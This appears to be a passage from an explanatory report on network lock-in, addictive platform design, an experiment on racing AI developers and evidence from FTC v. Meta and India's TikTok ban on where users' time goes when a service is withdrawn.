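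### Whether markets get stuck with the wrong product

In 1995 the economists Liebowitz and Margolis argued in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that harmful lock-in is much rarer than such models suggest. Sometimes an early accident settles which of two equally good products wins, without harming anyone, and sometimes people regret a choice that was sensible given what they knew. Liebowitz and Margolis see a market failure only if somebody knew, or could have found out, that a better alternative was feasible and worth its cost, and the market still did not move to it.

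Liebowitz and Margolis test this on another of Arthur's examples. Technology A gives its first ten adopters a payoff of 10 each, and the payoff rises by 1 with every further ten. B's payoff starts at only 4 but rises by 3. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after, although a hundred adopters would get 1,450 in total from A and 1,750 from B. (Liebowitz and Margolis print 2,090 for B, apparently a slip.) They reply that somebody who owned B could profit by paying the first ten adopters slightly more than 6 each, and the next ten slightly more than 3, to choose it. This would cost little over 90, which the owner could recover from later adopters, who gain far more. For the market to stay with A, somebody must know that B is better and fail to profit from it, while buyers consider only their immediate payoff.

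Liebowitz and Margolis's main historical case is the video recorder. They dispute the claim, still made in the online guide *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, that VHS was an inferior technology that won through lock-in. In their account, Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. VHS, whose larger cassette could hold a longer recording, launched there in 1977 and overtook Betamax within months. Of four *Consumer Reports* reviews, two rated the VHS picture better, one rated Betamax better, and one found no difference. VHS had a feature that buyers wanted, and it overcame a substantial lead.

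The objection is persuasive when a product's owner can charge for making it better. It is weaker for a less addictive social feed, because users pay nothing and the owner earns money from their time. A design that takes less of their time leaves the owner with less money to attract early users. The objection also does little to resolve Collingridge's dilemma, in which nobody knew of the harm when the technology spread. Liebowitz and Margolis would call that outcome regrettable rather than inefficient, but the technology would be just as hard to leave.

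### Impulse and judgement

In Arthur's model, adopters choose what is best for them at the time, but many people who scroll through social media later wish they had stopped sooner. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) represents this by dividing each user into an impulsive self and a considered self, and counts only the considered self's preferences as the user's welfare.

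The user sees one item after another. With probability $p$, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves straight on to the next without deciding anything. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to leave. It gets an average value of $v$ from each item while it is still interested, and its interest survives each item with probability $q$. Every item also costs $W$, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. On average, the considered self wants $1/(1-q)$ items. After its interest runs out, the impulsive self prolongs the session by another $p/(1-p)$ items, which cost $W$ each and bring no benefit. So

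$$\text{welfare} = \frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \text{items viewed} = \frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If welfare would be negative, the considered self never opens the app. With $v = 1.5$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$, the considered self wants ten items, and the results are as follows.

| Chance that an item triggers the impulse, $p$ | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
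| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that maximises engagement would choose 0.833, the point where the user gains nothing from visiting. It would see sessions steadily lengthen as it approached this value, but the user would suddenly quit if the platform went slightly past it.

Suppose the platform had instead made its posts more interesting, so that the considered self wanted 14 items and the impulsive self played no part. Sessions would again last 14 items, but welfare would be 7 instead of 1. The company cannot tell from session length alone which change it has made. Appealing to impulse is not always harmful, since a post that is hard to resist may also be more enjoyable. If $v$ rises by 0.4 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, welfare peaks at 6, when $p$ is 0.5 and sessions last 11 items. Engagement peaks at nearly 19 items, where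 welfare is again zero.

The platform in this model has no rivals and tries to make its users happy. It harms them because it mistakes long sessions for satisfaction, and an agreement between platforms to stop competing for attention would not correct that mistake. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), which also leaves out competing platforms, considers a remedy in which users commit to a pattern of engagement that steers the algorithm.

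### When rivals make each other's products more addictive

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models several free platforms that compete for one user's time and earn revenue from it. Each platform first chooses how addictive to make its product. The user then decides which platforms, if any, to join and how to divide time between them. Addictive features, such as infinite scrolling, lower the user's total benefit from a platform but raise the benefit of one more minute on it, which makes the product less worth joining but harder to put down. The user foresees these effects when deciding whether to join.

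If two platforms start with no addictive features, either can add a few and take some of the user's time from the other without losing the user. Both keep adding them until the user is about to drop one of the platforms.

In Ichihashi and Kim's numerical illustration, spending time $a$ on a platform with addictiveness $z$ is worth $1-e^{-(a-z)}$ to the user, and each unit of time spent subtracts 0.5 from the user's payoff. Solving the model for two amounts of available time gives these results.

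| Time the user has available | Platforms | Addictiveness | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One | 0 | 0.143 |
| 0.5 | Two | 0.050 | 0.112 |
| 1 | One | 0.307 | 0 |
| 1 | Two | 0.163 | 0.072 |

A user with 0.5 units of time would spend all of it on a single platform even without addictive features, so a monopolist gains nothing by adding them. Two competing platforms add them to win time from each other, but each still gets half of the user's time. If both removed the features, neither would lose revenue, and the user's welfare would rise to 0.192. When the user has 1 unit of time, a monopolist can use addictive features to increase total use, and it adds them until the user gains nothing by joining. Two competing platforms cannot go that far, because the user could drop one and spend the time on the other.

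Competition therefore makes products more addictive when attention is scarce and addictive features mostly redivide a fixed amount of time. Having more platforms has a similar effect, because it leaves less time for each. If addictive features are expensive to develop, competing platforms can overinvest in them even when users have time to spare. A common cap on addictiveness would then raise both profits and welfare. By contrast, firms in the race game without a hazard had nothing to gain from a joint stop.

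Limits on total screen time also help in this model. With two platforms, cutting the available time from 1 unit to 0.5 lowers addictiveness from 0.163 to 0.050 and raises welfare from 0.072 to 0.112. But a single user would not gain by adopting the limit, since one person's habits do not change how a platform designs its product.

The scarce-attention result depends on the assumption that a monopolist leaves out addictive features when it would earn the same with or without them. Ichihashi and Kim acknowledge that if the monopolist added them, competition would help users even when attention was scarce. They don't need this assumption if the features cost something to develop.

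### Whether competition rewards quality

In a 2020 paper that Ichihashi and Kim quote, Scott Morton and Dinielli blame addictive content on a lack of competition, arguing that Facebook can serve it because of its market power. *Algorithmic Addiction by Design* (2025) likewise presents addictive design as a way for large technology companies to maintain their dominance, which antitrust remedies could weaken. *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (2024), a review of research on manipulative design, found that some scholars think users put up with it because they have few alternatives, while others think companies exploit users "because if they do not, they will be replaced by competitors that will".

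The model of impulse and judgement partly supports the case for competition. A better rival would make leaving more attractive, which raises $W$. If $W$ rises from 1 to 1.2 in the worked example, the user stays away once $p$ exceeds 0.714 instead of 0.833. The platform then has to make its feed less compulsive to keep its audience.

Ichihashi and Kim also describe conditions under which competition works well. If a feature makes a product both more pleasant and harder to put down, rivals compete by offering more of it, and users benefit. If users could join only one platform, two or more rivals would drop addictive features, since no platform could take time from another after the user had joined. Platforms also drop these features when they earn money only from a subscription price that does not depend on time spent. But when total attention is fixed and there are at least two platforms,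 users are better off with free, more addictive services than with harmless ones at the price that competition would set.

In recent models, competition does not reliably help users, though the reasons differ. *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2025) models a new platform challenging an established one, where both can show harmful content that keeps people engaged. Some users are naive, meaning that they ignore this harm when they choose a platform. Users are better off in any outcome where everyone joins the established platform than in any outcome where some join the new one. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, users do not ignore such harm when choosing a platform, but competition can still make them worse off.

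*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies a different arrangement, in which a software agent working for the user compares recommendations from several platforms. The platforms can misdescribe their items, and the agent can check only the items its user has consumed, so access to more platforms may leave the user no better off. The paper also finds conditions on what the platforms offer and how they report it that guarantee an improvement over the user's original platform. It examines whether platforms describe their items honestly, not whether they design them to be compulsive, so it supports Ichihashi and Kim only in a general way.

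The disagreement depends mostly on where addictive features draw users' time from and whether users notice the harm. If the time comes mainly from sleep, work or friends, a monopolist has as much reason as any other firm to use these features, and competition can restrain their use. If it comes mainly from other apps, competition makes the problem worse. Competition can reward a less harmful product only if users notice the harm when they choose what to use. A market may also have both problems, with users who don't notice the harm and have little spare time.

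### What happens if one platform softens its feed

A platform that softens its feed alone carries out a rollback while its rivals keep their designs. The models predict different results.

| Model | Use of the softened feed | Where the lost time goes | Rivals' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing returns | No change until the duller design outweighs the platform's lead, then newcomers go elsewhere | To the rival | None |
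| Impulse and judgement | Shorter sessions, but no fewer visits | To other activities, which may include rivals | None |
| Addictive platforms, scarce attention | Less time, but nobody quits | Entirely to rivals | More addictive products |
| Addictive platforms, plentiful attention | Less time, but nobody quits | Away from all platforms | None |

Arthur's model implies that lock-in can protect a platform that softens its feed. After the sequence of seven arrivals, A has six adopters and B has one, and even a newcomer who naturally prefers B values A more by 5. A could make its feed duller and still win every newcomer, as long as its value to them fell by less than 5. When A led by four to one, that limit was only 1. A dominant network therefore has more freedom to soften its feed than one that is level with its rival. If A withdrew, every newcomer would choose B, but only because the model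 assumes that everyone must choose one or the other.

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform that cuts $p$ from 0.8 to 0.5 shortens sessions from 14 items to 11 and so loses 21% of its users' time, while users' welfare rises from 1 to 4. The considered self did not want to spend any of the lost time. A platform that had already driven people away with a more compulsive feed would increase use by making the feed less compulsive.

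Ichihashi and Kim do not discuss a platform that unilaterally becomes less addictive, but their equations cover the case. When the two platforms compete for 0.5 units of a user's time and one removes its addictive features, its time falls from 0.25 to 0.225 and the rival gains the difference. Because the user now spends more time on the rival's product, joining it is worth more to them, and the rival can raise its addictiveness from 0.050 to 0.062 without losing the user. If it does, the first platform ends up with 12% less time than it started with.

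The user's welfare still rises here, from 0.112 to 0.143, even though the replacement rate is 1 and the rival's product has become more addictive. As in the earlier rollback example, the user gains more from the improvement to the hours that stay than they lose from the hours that leave.

If the user has 2 units of time available, each platform starts with an addictiveness of 0.307 and gets 1 unit. A platform that removes its addictive features loses 31% of the time the user spends on it. None of that time goes to the rival, and the rival has no reason to change its product. The model thus gives a replacement rate of 1 or 0, depending on how scarce attention is.

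Rivals might also respond by changing how many ads they show. In an example from *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024), a competitor that becomes more addictive can push Instagram to show fewer ads to hold its users' time. By the same logic, a platform that makes its feed less addictive might allow its rivals to show more ads.

Most of these models predict that people will spend less time on a softened feed, so observing a drop does little to show which model is right. Measuring time spent on rival apps would distinguish models in which attention is scarce from those in which it is plentiful. Measuring the number of visits separately from their length would show whether people are leaving or just ending each visit sooner.

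## Experiments on racing developers and on users who would quit together

The models assume that firms and users choose whatever benefits them most. Two kinds of experiment have tested how participants choose in practice, without altering any platform's feed. In the first, volunteers or language models run imaginary companies in a race. In the second, students say how much money they would want to give up TikTok or Instagram, first alone and then along with everyone else at their college.

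### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and had each run a company in a technology race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Safe development moved a company forward 1 step and unsafe development 1.5. Every race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

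Unsafe work also earned more in each round, 2.4 units instead of 1 against a rival who played safe and 2 instead of 0.6 against a rival who played unsafe. But most of the money was in a 100-unit prize, which went to the player who was ahead at the end or was split if the players were tied. Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe. For a winner who had played unsafe in every round, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

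For players who made the same choice throughout, these rules give the following expected earnings over nine rounds.

| The player's choice and the rival's | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, unsafe work earns more whatever the rival does, and both players earn slightly more if both race than if both hold back. At 60% and 90%, the table describes a stag hunt, because each player does best by matching the other. But players could also mix safe and unsafe rounds. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe round in nine wins the whole prize at a ninth of the maximum risk. This strategy is worth about 103 units in the 60% group and 99 in the 90% group, compared with 59 for staying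 safe. Players in every group therefore had a strong incentive to edge ahead.

From the second round on, players chose unsafe work 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned only the comparison between 60% and 90%, where the extra danger made no measurable difference. They added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two. After they adjusted for nationality, sex, age and taste for risk, the 10% group no longer differed clearly from the others.

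A player's choice depended much more on what the rival had just done. The odds that a player would choose unsafe work were more than twice as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. Players who had fallen behind also chose unsafe work more often, which is the finding in the paper's title, but the evidence for it is weaker. The pattern is clearest in rounds after both players had chosen safe work, where the odds were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. Even there, the result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When players had just chosen unsafe work themselves, the estimated odds of choosing it again were lower for those further behind. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

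How players responded to a rival's last move bears on the replacement argument's fifth premise, that rivals will not follow a firm's example. If restraint tends to bring restraint in return, a developer that slows down may lead its rival to slow down too. The experiment is consistent with this but cannot establish it, because the researchers did not control the rival's moves. Pairing people with a programmed opponent that always plays safe would test it more directly. A safe move might lead a rival to play safe too, but players lost the prize if they kept playing safe and their rival didn't.

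The prize of 100 units was worth £2, and players could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed £2. Such small stakes may have made players take more risks because they had little to lose, or compete less because they had little to win. The danger also fell only on the winner, whereas an AI disaster could ruin the loser and the public too. Players had no board, customers or regulator, could not talk to each other, and could slow down but not stop. The 56% is therefore not an estimate of how often AI companies would cut corners. The experiment does show that people will take risks in a race even if they have no particular taste for risk. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed payment to widely varying payouts, and that choice did not predict how often they would choose unsafe work.

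### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen unsafe work 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%. However, the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices, predicted this model's choices poorly.

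The models also varied much less from one race to the next than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds of all the races into eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 player followed one of two. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe work almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, so its average of 33% does not describe how it played in any one group. An evolutionary model in which players copy whichever strategies earn more predicts that unsafe play falls from 99% at the lowest maximum risk to 2% at the highest, but people hardly responded to the maximum risk.

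Changing a short description of the company's executive from the most cautious version to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points in the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time.

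Language models are therefore poor substitutes for people in this game, let alone for companies. But their results suggest that a race's incentives don't alone determine how everyone in it will behave. With the same prize and risks, some players raced in most rounds and others in very few.

### The price of leaving alone and of leaving together

A student who would like to quit Instagram has a problem much like a developer's, because everyone else will carry on. To measure it, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, surveyed American college students in the summer of 2023. The *American Economic Review* published the study in December 2025. The main results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, who priced four weeks without the app in several steps:

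1. Practice: each student first priced four weeks without Uber, to learn the method.
2. Leaving alone: the survey offered the student a random sum of up to $200 to deactivate the account while everyone else stayed. After a yes the next offer was lower, and after a no it was higher, until the student's price lay within a $20 range.
3. Leaving after others: the researchers described a mass deactivation, which they would carry out if they recruited more than two thirds of the students at that university. The student then named a price for leaving when the researchers had also offered every other participant money to leave.
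4. Leaving together: the student chose for everyone, between all participants leaving and all of them staying. Students who wanted everyone to leave then said whether they would still choose this if they could have money for keeping everyone on. The largest sum they turned down shows what they would pay for a joint stop. Students who wanted everyone to stay said how much they would need to be paid to change their minds.

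To encourage honest answers, the researchers said that a computer would draw an offer for one randomly selected student at each university. If the offer was above the student's price, the student would leave and receive the whole offer. If it was below, there would be no deal. Asking for more than they needed to leave could therefore never raise a student's payment, but it could lose them the deal. In the last step, the researchers promised to pay the other students exactly what each needed to leave, so that the student naming a price would not have to worry about them.

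A separate group of 272 students went through the same steps for map apps such as Google Maps, where being the only person without the app should matter less.

| Average for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram | Map apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 | Wants $49 |
| Leaving after others have been asked to | Wants $39 | Wants $37 | Wants $41 |
| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 | Wants $17 |

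Of the TikTok users, 60% would pay for users to quit together, as would 46% of the Instagram users. Students who did not use the apps were even more willing to pay, offering an average of $65 for others to leave TikTok and $39 for them to leave Instagram. The Instagram users would pay an average of $6, which is not clearly different from zero because their answers varied widely, giving a margin of error of about $14 either way.

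Bursztyn and colleagues also asked students, with no money involved, whether they would prefer to live in a world without the app. Of the TikTok users, 33% said yes, compared with 57% of the Instagram users. The two measures rank the apps in opposite orders, so neither gives a reliable count of how many users feel trapped. Asked why they still used an app they wished did not exist, 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users mentioned a fear of missing out. A third of these TikTok users mentioned addiction, compared with 11% of the Instagram users.

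The results for map apps reveal a weakness in the study. Their average value also fell, by $32, when the question changed from leaving alone to leaving together, although few people use a map app because their friends do. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that students may dislike big technology companies, or other people's phone habits. The fall was significantly larger for Instagram, at $53, so part of it does seem specific to social media. But if the $32 came entirely from general attitudes or how the researchers asked the question, subtracting it would leave both social apps with a positive average value, of about $8 for TikTok and $26 for Instagram. The evidence that joining is partly defensive is therefore stronger than the evidence that the average user would be better off without the app.

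The sample was also self-selected, because only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users were willing to take part in a deactivation study. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram. Weighting the two groups by size lowers the share of Instagram users with that preference from 57% to about 47%, which is still nearly half.

*How do social media platforms trap users in networks they would rather* (Donaldson, 2026) describes a later UNSW Business School study with similar findings. The study found that platforms can hold people in "bad networks", where taking part harms them but staying out would leave them even worse off.

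### Users in a prisoner's dilemma

The three TikTok averages give one student's payoffs in a game with the rest of the college. The payoffs below set the value of everyone leaving at zero.

| | Others stay | Others leave |
|---|---|---|
| The student stays | −$24 | $39 |
| The student leaves | −$79 | $0 |

The student is better off staying, by $55 if the others stay and by $39 if they leave. Yet the student would rather have everyone leave than everyone stay. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a pledge to quit together would need enforcing. Bursztyn and colleagues also doubt that helping students coordinate would be enough. But these figures are averages. Nearly 30% of the TikTok users wanted no money to leave once the others had been asked to, and for them a credible pledge might be enough. More might feel the same if everyone they knew left, rather than just the participants at their own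 college.

Developers and users can thus both be unable to stop alone but better off if everyone stops. On social media, however, users may want to stop together while the companies, which face no danger themselves, would rather keep racing.

If one social media company withdraws its product, even if its competitors do not, all of its users quit at once, which they could not arrange for themselves. A student who would want to be paid $55 to quit TikTok alone might be glad to see it close.

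Closing a network may also push each user towards its rivals more strongly than leaving alone would. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports another experiment with real money, in which people valued other social apps substantially more under a proposed American ban on TikTok than when they alone deactivated it. Friends who lose a network together can regroup elsewhere, which gives each of them more people to follow than someone who leaves alone. Experiments that pay individuals to quit may therefore underestimate the replacement rate for a full withdrawal.

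A company that does not want to close could still make it easier for users to leave. In the policy brief *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out that a platform can raise demand by making life worse for non-users, without improving the product. They favour regulating features that widen the divide between people with and without accounts. A firm could roll back such features on its own. Users who quit alone would then be less disadvantaged, but the firm would lose some of the users who had stayed because of those features.

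### Whether stated wishes predict behaviour

A sceptic could reply that people often say they want one thing and do another. The same dispute arose in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, had accused Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, of holding an illegal monopoly. It argued in part that the apps had got worse, citing Meta's own surveys. Users had become less likely to say that the apps cared about them or were good for the world, and they said they wanted more posts from friends.

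The court, which ruled for Meta, found that the ratings mostly followed the news about the company. They rose when Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced plans to give away much of his wealth, and they differed widely between countries where the apps were identical. An internal Meta study had found no consistent link between the ratings and how often people posted or how much advertising revenue the company earned.

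On friends' posts, the court preferred to look at what users did. Time on Facebook barely changed when Meta showed some people more of these posts and others fewer. On Instagram, Meta had also kept a control group from seeing Reels, its short videos from strangers. Users who had Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. The court concluded that Meta was "giving its customers what they want".

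The court had good reason to distrust the ratings, since a person's opinion of a company is weak evidence of the quality of its product. Time spent is also a poor measure of what people want. In the model of impulse and judgement, users can spend longer in each session while gaining less from it. And people decide how long to spend on Instagram while everyone else is still there, so we cannot tell from their use whether they would prefer that everyone left.

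Users ordinarily face the choice of whether to quit on their own, and the students' answers about that choice match their behaviour. Of the TikTok users, 92% wanted money to quit on their own, and in ordinary life, where nobody pays them to leave, they stay. The FTC had argued that dissatisfied users who kept using Meta's apps must have no alternatives, and the court replied that they had several and were using them "in droves". The collective-trap study suggests that both could be partly right. Most of the students also had accounts on other platforms, but another app does not replace a network that their friends still use.

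The objection applies more strongly to the answers about a joint stop, because nobody has seen how the students would behave in one. The researchers did not recruit two thirds of the students at any university, so the mass deactivation never took place. Even if it had, each student had only a small chance of being the one who chose for everyone, so students could vote to switch off TikTok just to express disapproval of it. However, the Instagram users put the chance of the mass deactivation going ahead at 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely were no less keen on a joint stop. Bursztyn and colleagues leave open whether students who quit together would stay away after the four weeks.

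## Where users go when a service is cut off

Researchers can survey people about how much money they would want for giving up TikTok, but outages, bans and paid experiments show what people do with their time once a service is gone. This tests whether demand continues and whether rivals can meet it. Much of the evidence comes from the FTC's monopoly case against Meta, in which the FTC argued that Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Meta replied that people also treat TikTok and YouTube as alternatives, and supported this with evidence from a paid experiment, three outages and a national ban. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found the evidence convincing and noted that the FTC had no measurements of its own to counter it. The FTC filed a notice of appeal in January 2026.

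The court wanted to know which apps people turn to first when they cannot use Meta's. The replacement argument depends instead on what share of the time they would have spent on Meta's apps goes to any rival.

### Paying people to use Facebook and Instagram less

The court's "single best evidence" was an experiment by John List, an economist who testified for Meta. List recruited about 6,000 people and had them install software that recorded how long they used each app on their phones. After four weeks, he randomly split them into two groups. For the next four weeks, one group earned $4 for each hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram, while the other received a fixed weekly payment. The $4 offer reduced use by about two thirds.

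Among people paid to use Facebook less, YouTube gained the most time of any app, followed by Instagram and TikTok. Among those paid to use Instagram less, YouTube again gained the most, followed by Facebook and TikTok. The court ignored web browsers, which gained more time than some of these apps, because people use a browser to reach something else.

List also adjusted for people's existing habits. Someone who already spends a tenth of the day on YouTube might spend a tenth of any free hour there too, without thinking of it as a substitute for Instagram. List therefore divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of people's time before the payments began. A ratio above 1 means the app gained more than its usual share.

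*Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026), which List co-wrote, gives the full results. The table compares its shares of the lost time with the ratios List gave the court.

| Where the time went | Share of lost Facebook time | List's ratio | Share of lost Instagram time | List's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | – | – | 13% | 2.4 |
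| Instagram | 5% | 4.0 | – | – |
| TikTok | 5% | 2.7 | 10% | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 8% | 2.1 | 19% | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1% | 1.9 | 2% | 2.1 |
| Web browsers | 10% | About 1 or less | 18% | 1.6 |
| Games | 14% | About 1 or less | 3% | About 1 or less |
| Other apps | 18% | About 1 or less | 5% | About 1 or less |
| Off the phone | 39% | Not counted | 29% | Not counted |

TikTok replaced little of the time people had spent on Facebook, despite its ratio of 2.7. The people paid to leave Facebook spent 56 fewer minutes a day on it than the control group did. About 34 of those minutes went to other apps, including fewer than three to TikTok. The ratio is 2.7 because TikTok received 8% of those 34 minutes, and had previously accounted for about 3% of the time these people spent on other apps. The ratio excludes the remaining 22 minutes, which people spent off their phones. TikTok's gain was only 5%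 of all 56 minutes. An app that hardly anyone uses could have a high ratio while replacing almost none of the time spent on Facebook.

TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat together took 14% of the time that people stopped spending on Facebook and 32% of the time they stopped spending on Instagram. These shares rise to 19% and 45% if Meta's other app is included, and to 61% and 71% if every phone app is counted as a rival.

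In an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Clement Mulock objects that the court confused displaced time with substitution. Someone who gets a puppy may spend less time at the gym, but that does not make puppies and gyms competitors. Mulock also points out that the largest share of the displaced time in Meta's own experiment went to activities off the phone. The first objection matters for the legal question of whether TikTok limits Meta's power to show more ads. The replacement rate measures where the hours go, whatever users think of the alternatives, so the second objection bears on it directly and the first matters less.

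Some of the time off the phone was still screen time, though. Goodman and colleagues calculated time off the phone as whatever remained of the day, so it would include time spent on YouTube on a television by a person who had switched from Instagram on a phone. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for this share runs from 21% to 58% for Facebook, and from zero to 59% for Instagram. People did not make up for the lost time after the payments ended, when the paid group used the apps no more than the control group did.

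### Outages and the rise of TikTok

During a 90-minute YouTube outage in 2018, 6% more people used Facebook's mobile app, and total time on Facebook rose by 7%. When Meta's apps went offline for several hours in October 2021, TikTok gained the most time among other apps, followed by YouTube. Snapchat, which the FTC considered Meta's closest competitor, gained less than a third as much as TikTok.

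TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, when a national ban was about to take effect. Americans used Instagram 58% or 72% more than in the same hours on earlier weekends, and Facebook 10% or 12% more, depending on the measurement. Teenagers doubled their time on Instagram. YouTube's analysts found that people who tried to open TikTok during the outage and opened something else within five minutes spent the most time on Facebook, then Instagram, and less on YouTube. Advertisers moved to Meta too, according to a study cited in *Economic Experiments Weaken the FTC's Case Against Meta*, a commentary from the technology-policy think tank ITIF.

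Each of these percentages measures a rival's growth against its own previous size, so none is a replacement rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed service loses 100 million hours of use and a rival's use rises by 60%. If the rival previously had 50 million hours, it has gained 30 million, and the replacement rate is at least 0.3. If it had 10 million, the same 60% rise gives a rate of only 0.06.

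People can also wait out a short outage. Someone who would have watched TikTok at noon can watch it in the evening, and no competitor can build a substitute in half a day. Outages therefore show which apps people already have available, but they are weak evidence of what people would settle on after a month.

In 2021, Meta also estimated how much time it was losing to TikTok while both were running. It put the loss at 4–7% of active users' time on Facebook and 4–5% on Instagram, but many of those users had not installed TikTok. Among Facebook users who had, the estimated loss was 17–26%. The court thought the higher range was closer to the present effect, since TikTok's American audience has grown by about 80% since 2020. These estimates are not replacement rates either, but they suggest that a firm with a duller feed could lose a large part of its users' time to a rival without closing anything.

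### India after TikTok

India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese-owned apps in June 2020. According to the researcher Devashish Gosain, the banned apps disappeared from the app stores and stopped working on phones that already had them. The ban gave rivals months rather than hours to respond.

List estimated the ban's effect by comparing India with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries that stands in for India without the ban. List chose the countries and weights so that the mix followed India's use of each Meta app up to June 2020. For example, if time on an app had been growing by 10% a year in India, 5% in one country and 15% in another, an equal mix of the two other countries would match India's growth before the ban. Any gap that opened between India and the mix after the ban would be the estimated effect.

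Two weeks into the ban, Indians were spending over 20% more time on Facebook, while time in the synthetic control had fallen. After nine months, their time on Facebook had risen by over 60%, while the control showed no change. Their time on Instagram had risen by 150%, compared with about 25% in the control, so they were spending about twice as long on Instagram as expected without the ban.

The method assumes that nothing else changed how people used these apps in India alone during those months. But Instagram introduced its short-video feature, Reels, which Business of Apps, a trade publication, names as the apparent reason Instagram gained more from the ban than any other app. The growth belongs in the replacement rate if Instagram launched Reels because TikTok had gone, but some of it would have come without a ban if Instagram would have launched Reels anyway.

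Indian companies also moved quickly. One video app said it had gained 22 million users in 48 hours, according to Reuters' *Indian video-sharing apps surge in popularity on TikTok ban* (2020). Data from Sensor Tower, an app-analytics company, show about 10 million downloads of Snack Video in the three weeks after the announcement, 59 times as many as in the three weeks before. MX TakaTak launched on 9 July and had around 50 million downloads by the end of September, according to Inc42's *MX TakaTak, Josh & Moj Take Premium Slots In Google Download Rankings*. If a popular product disappears and others can copy it, users do not lack alternatives for long.

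Viewing time recovered much more slowly than downloads. The Emirati newspaper The National reported figures from the consultancy RedSeer showing that Indians spent 165 billion minutes on short-video apps in June 2020 and only 80 billion in October. TikTok had held 90% of the market. If that share refers to viewing time, TikTok supplied about 149 billion of June's minutes and its rivals about 16 billion. The rivals had therefore gained about 64 billion minutes by October, a replacement rate of about 0.43. The newspaper also gave a more recent market size of 110 billion minutes a month, which would raise the rate to 0.63.

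This calculation is rough. It includes any growth the rivals would have had without the ban, which inflates the rate, and leaves out people who moved from TikTok to ordinary Facebook posts or long YouTube videos, which lowers it. Still, it covers the whole short-video market, including the global companies, whereas List measured only Meta's apps.

In a survey Quartz reported in December 2020, the main reasons TikTok users gave for not moving to similar apps were poor content and too few posts. Respondents in *Regulating Social Media* (2025), a survey about a TikTok ban in Nepal, missed TikTok's recommendations and its tools for making videos together, and one said that small creators had vanished from the digital world. A rival can copy the software in weeks but needs longer to attract the people who make the videos.

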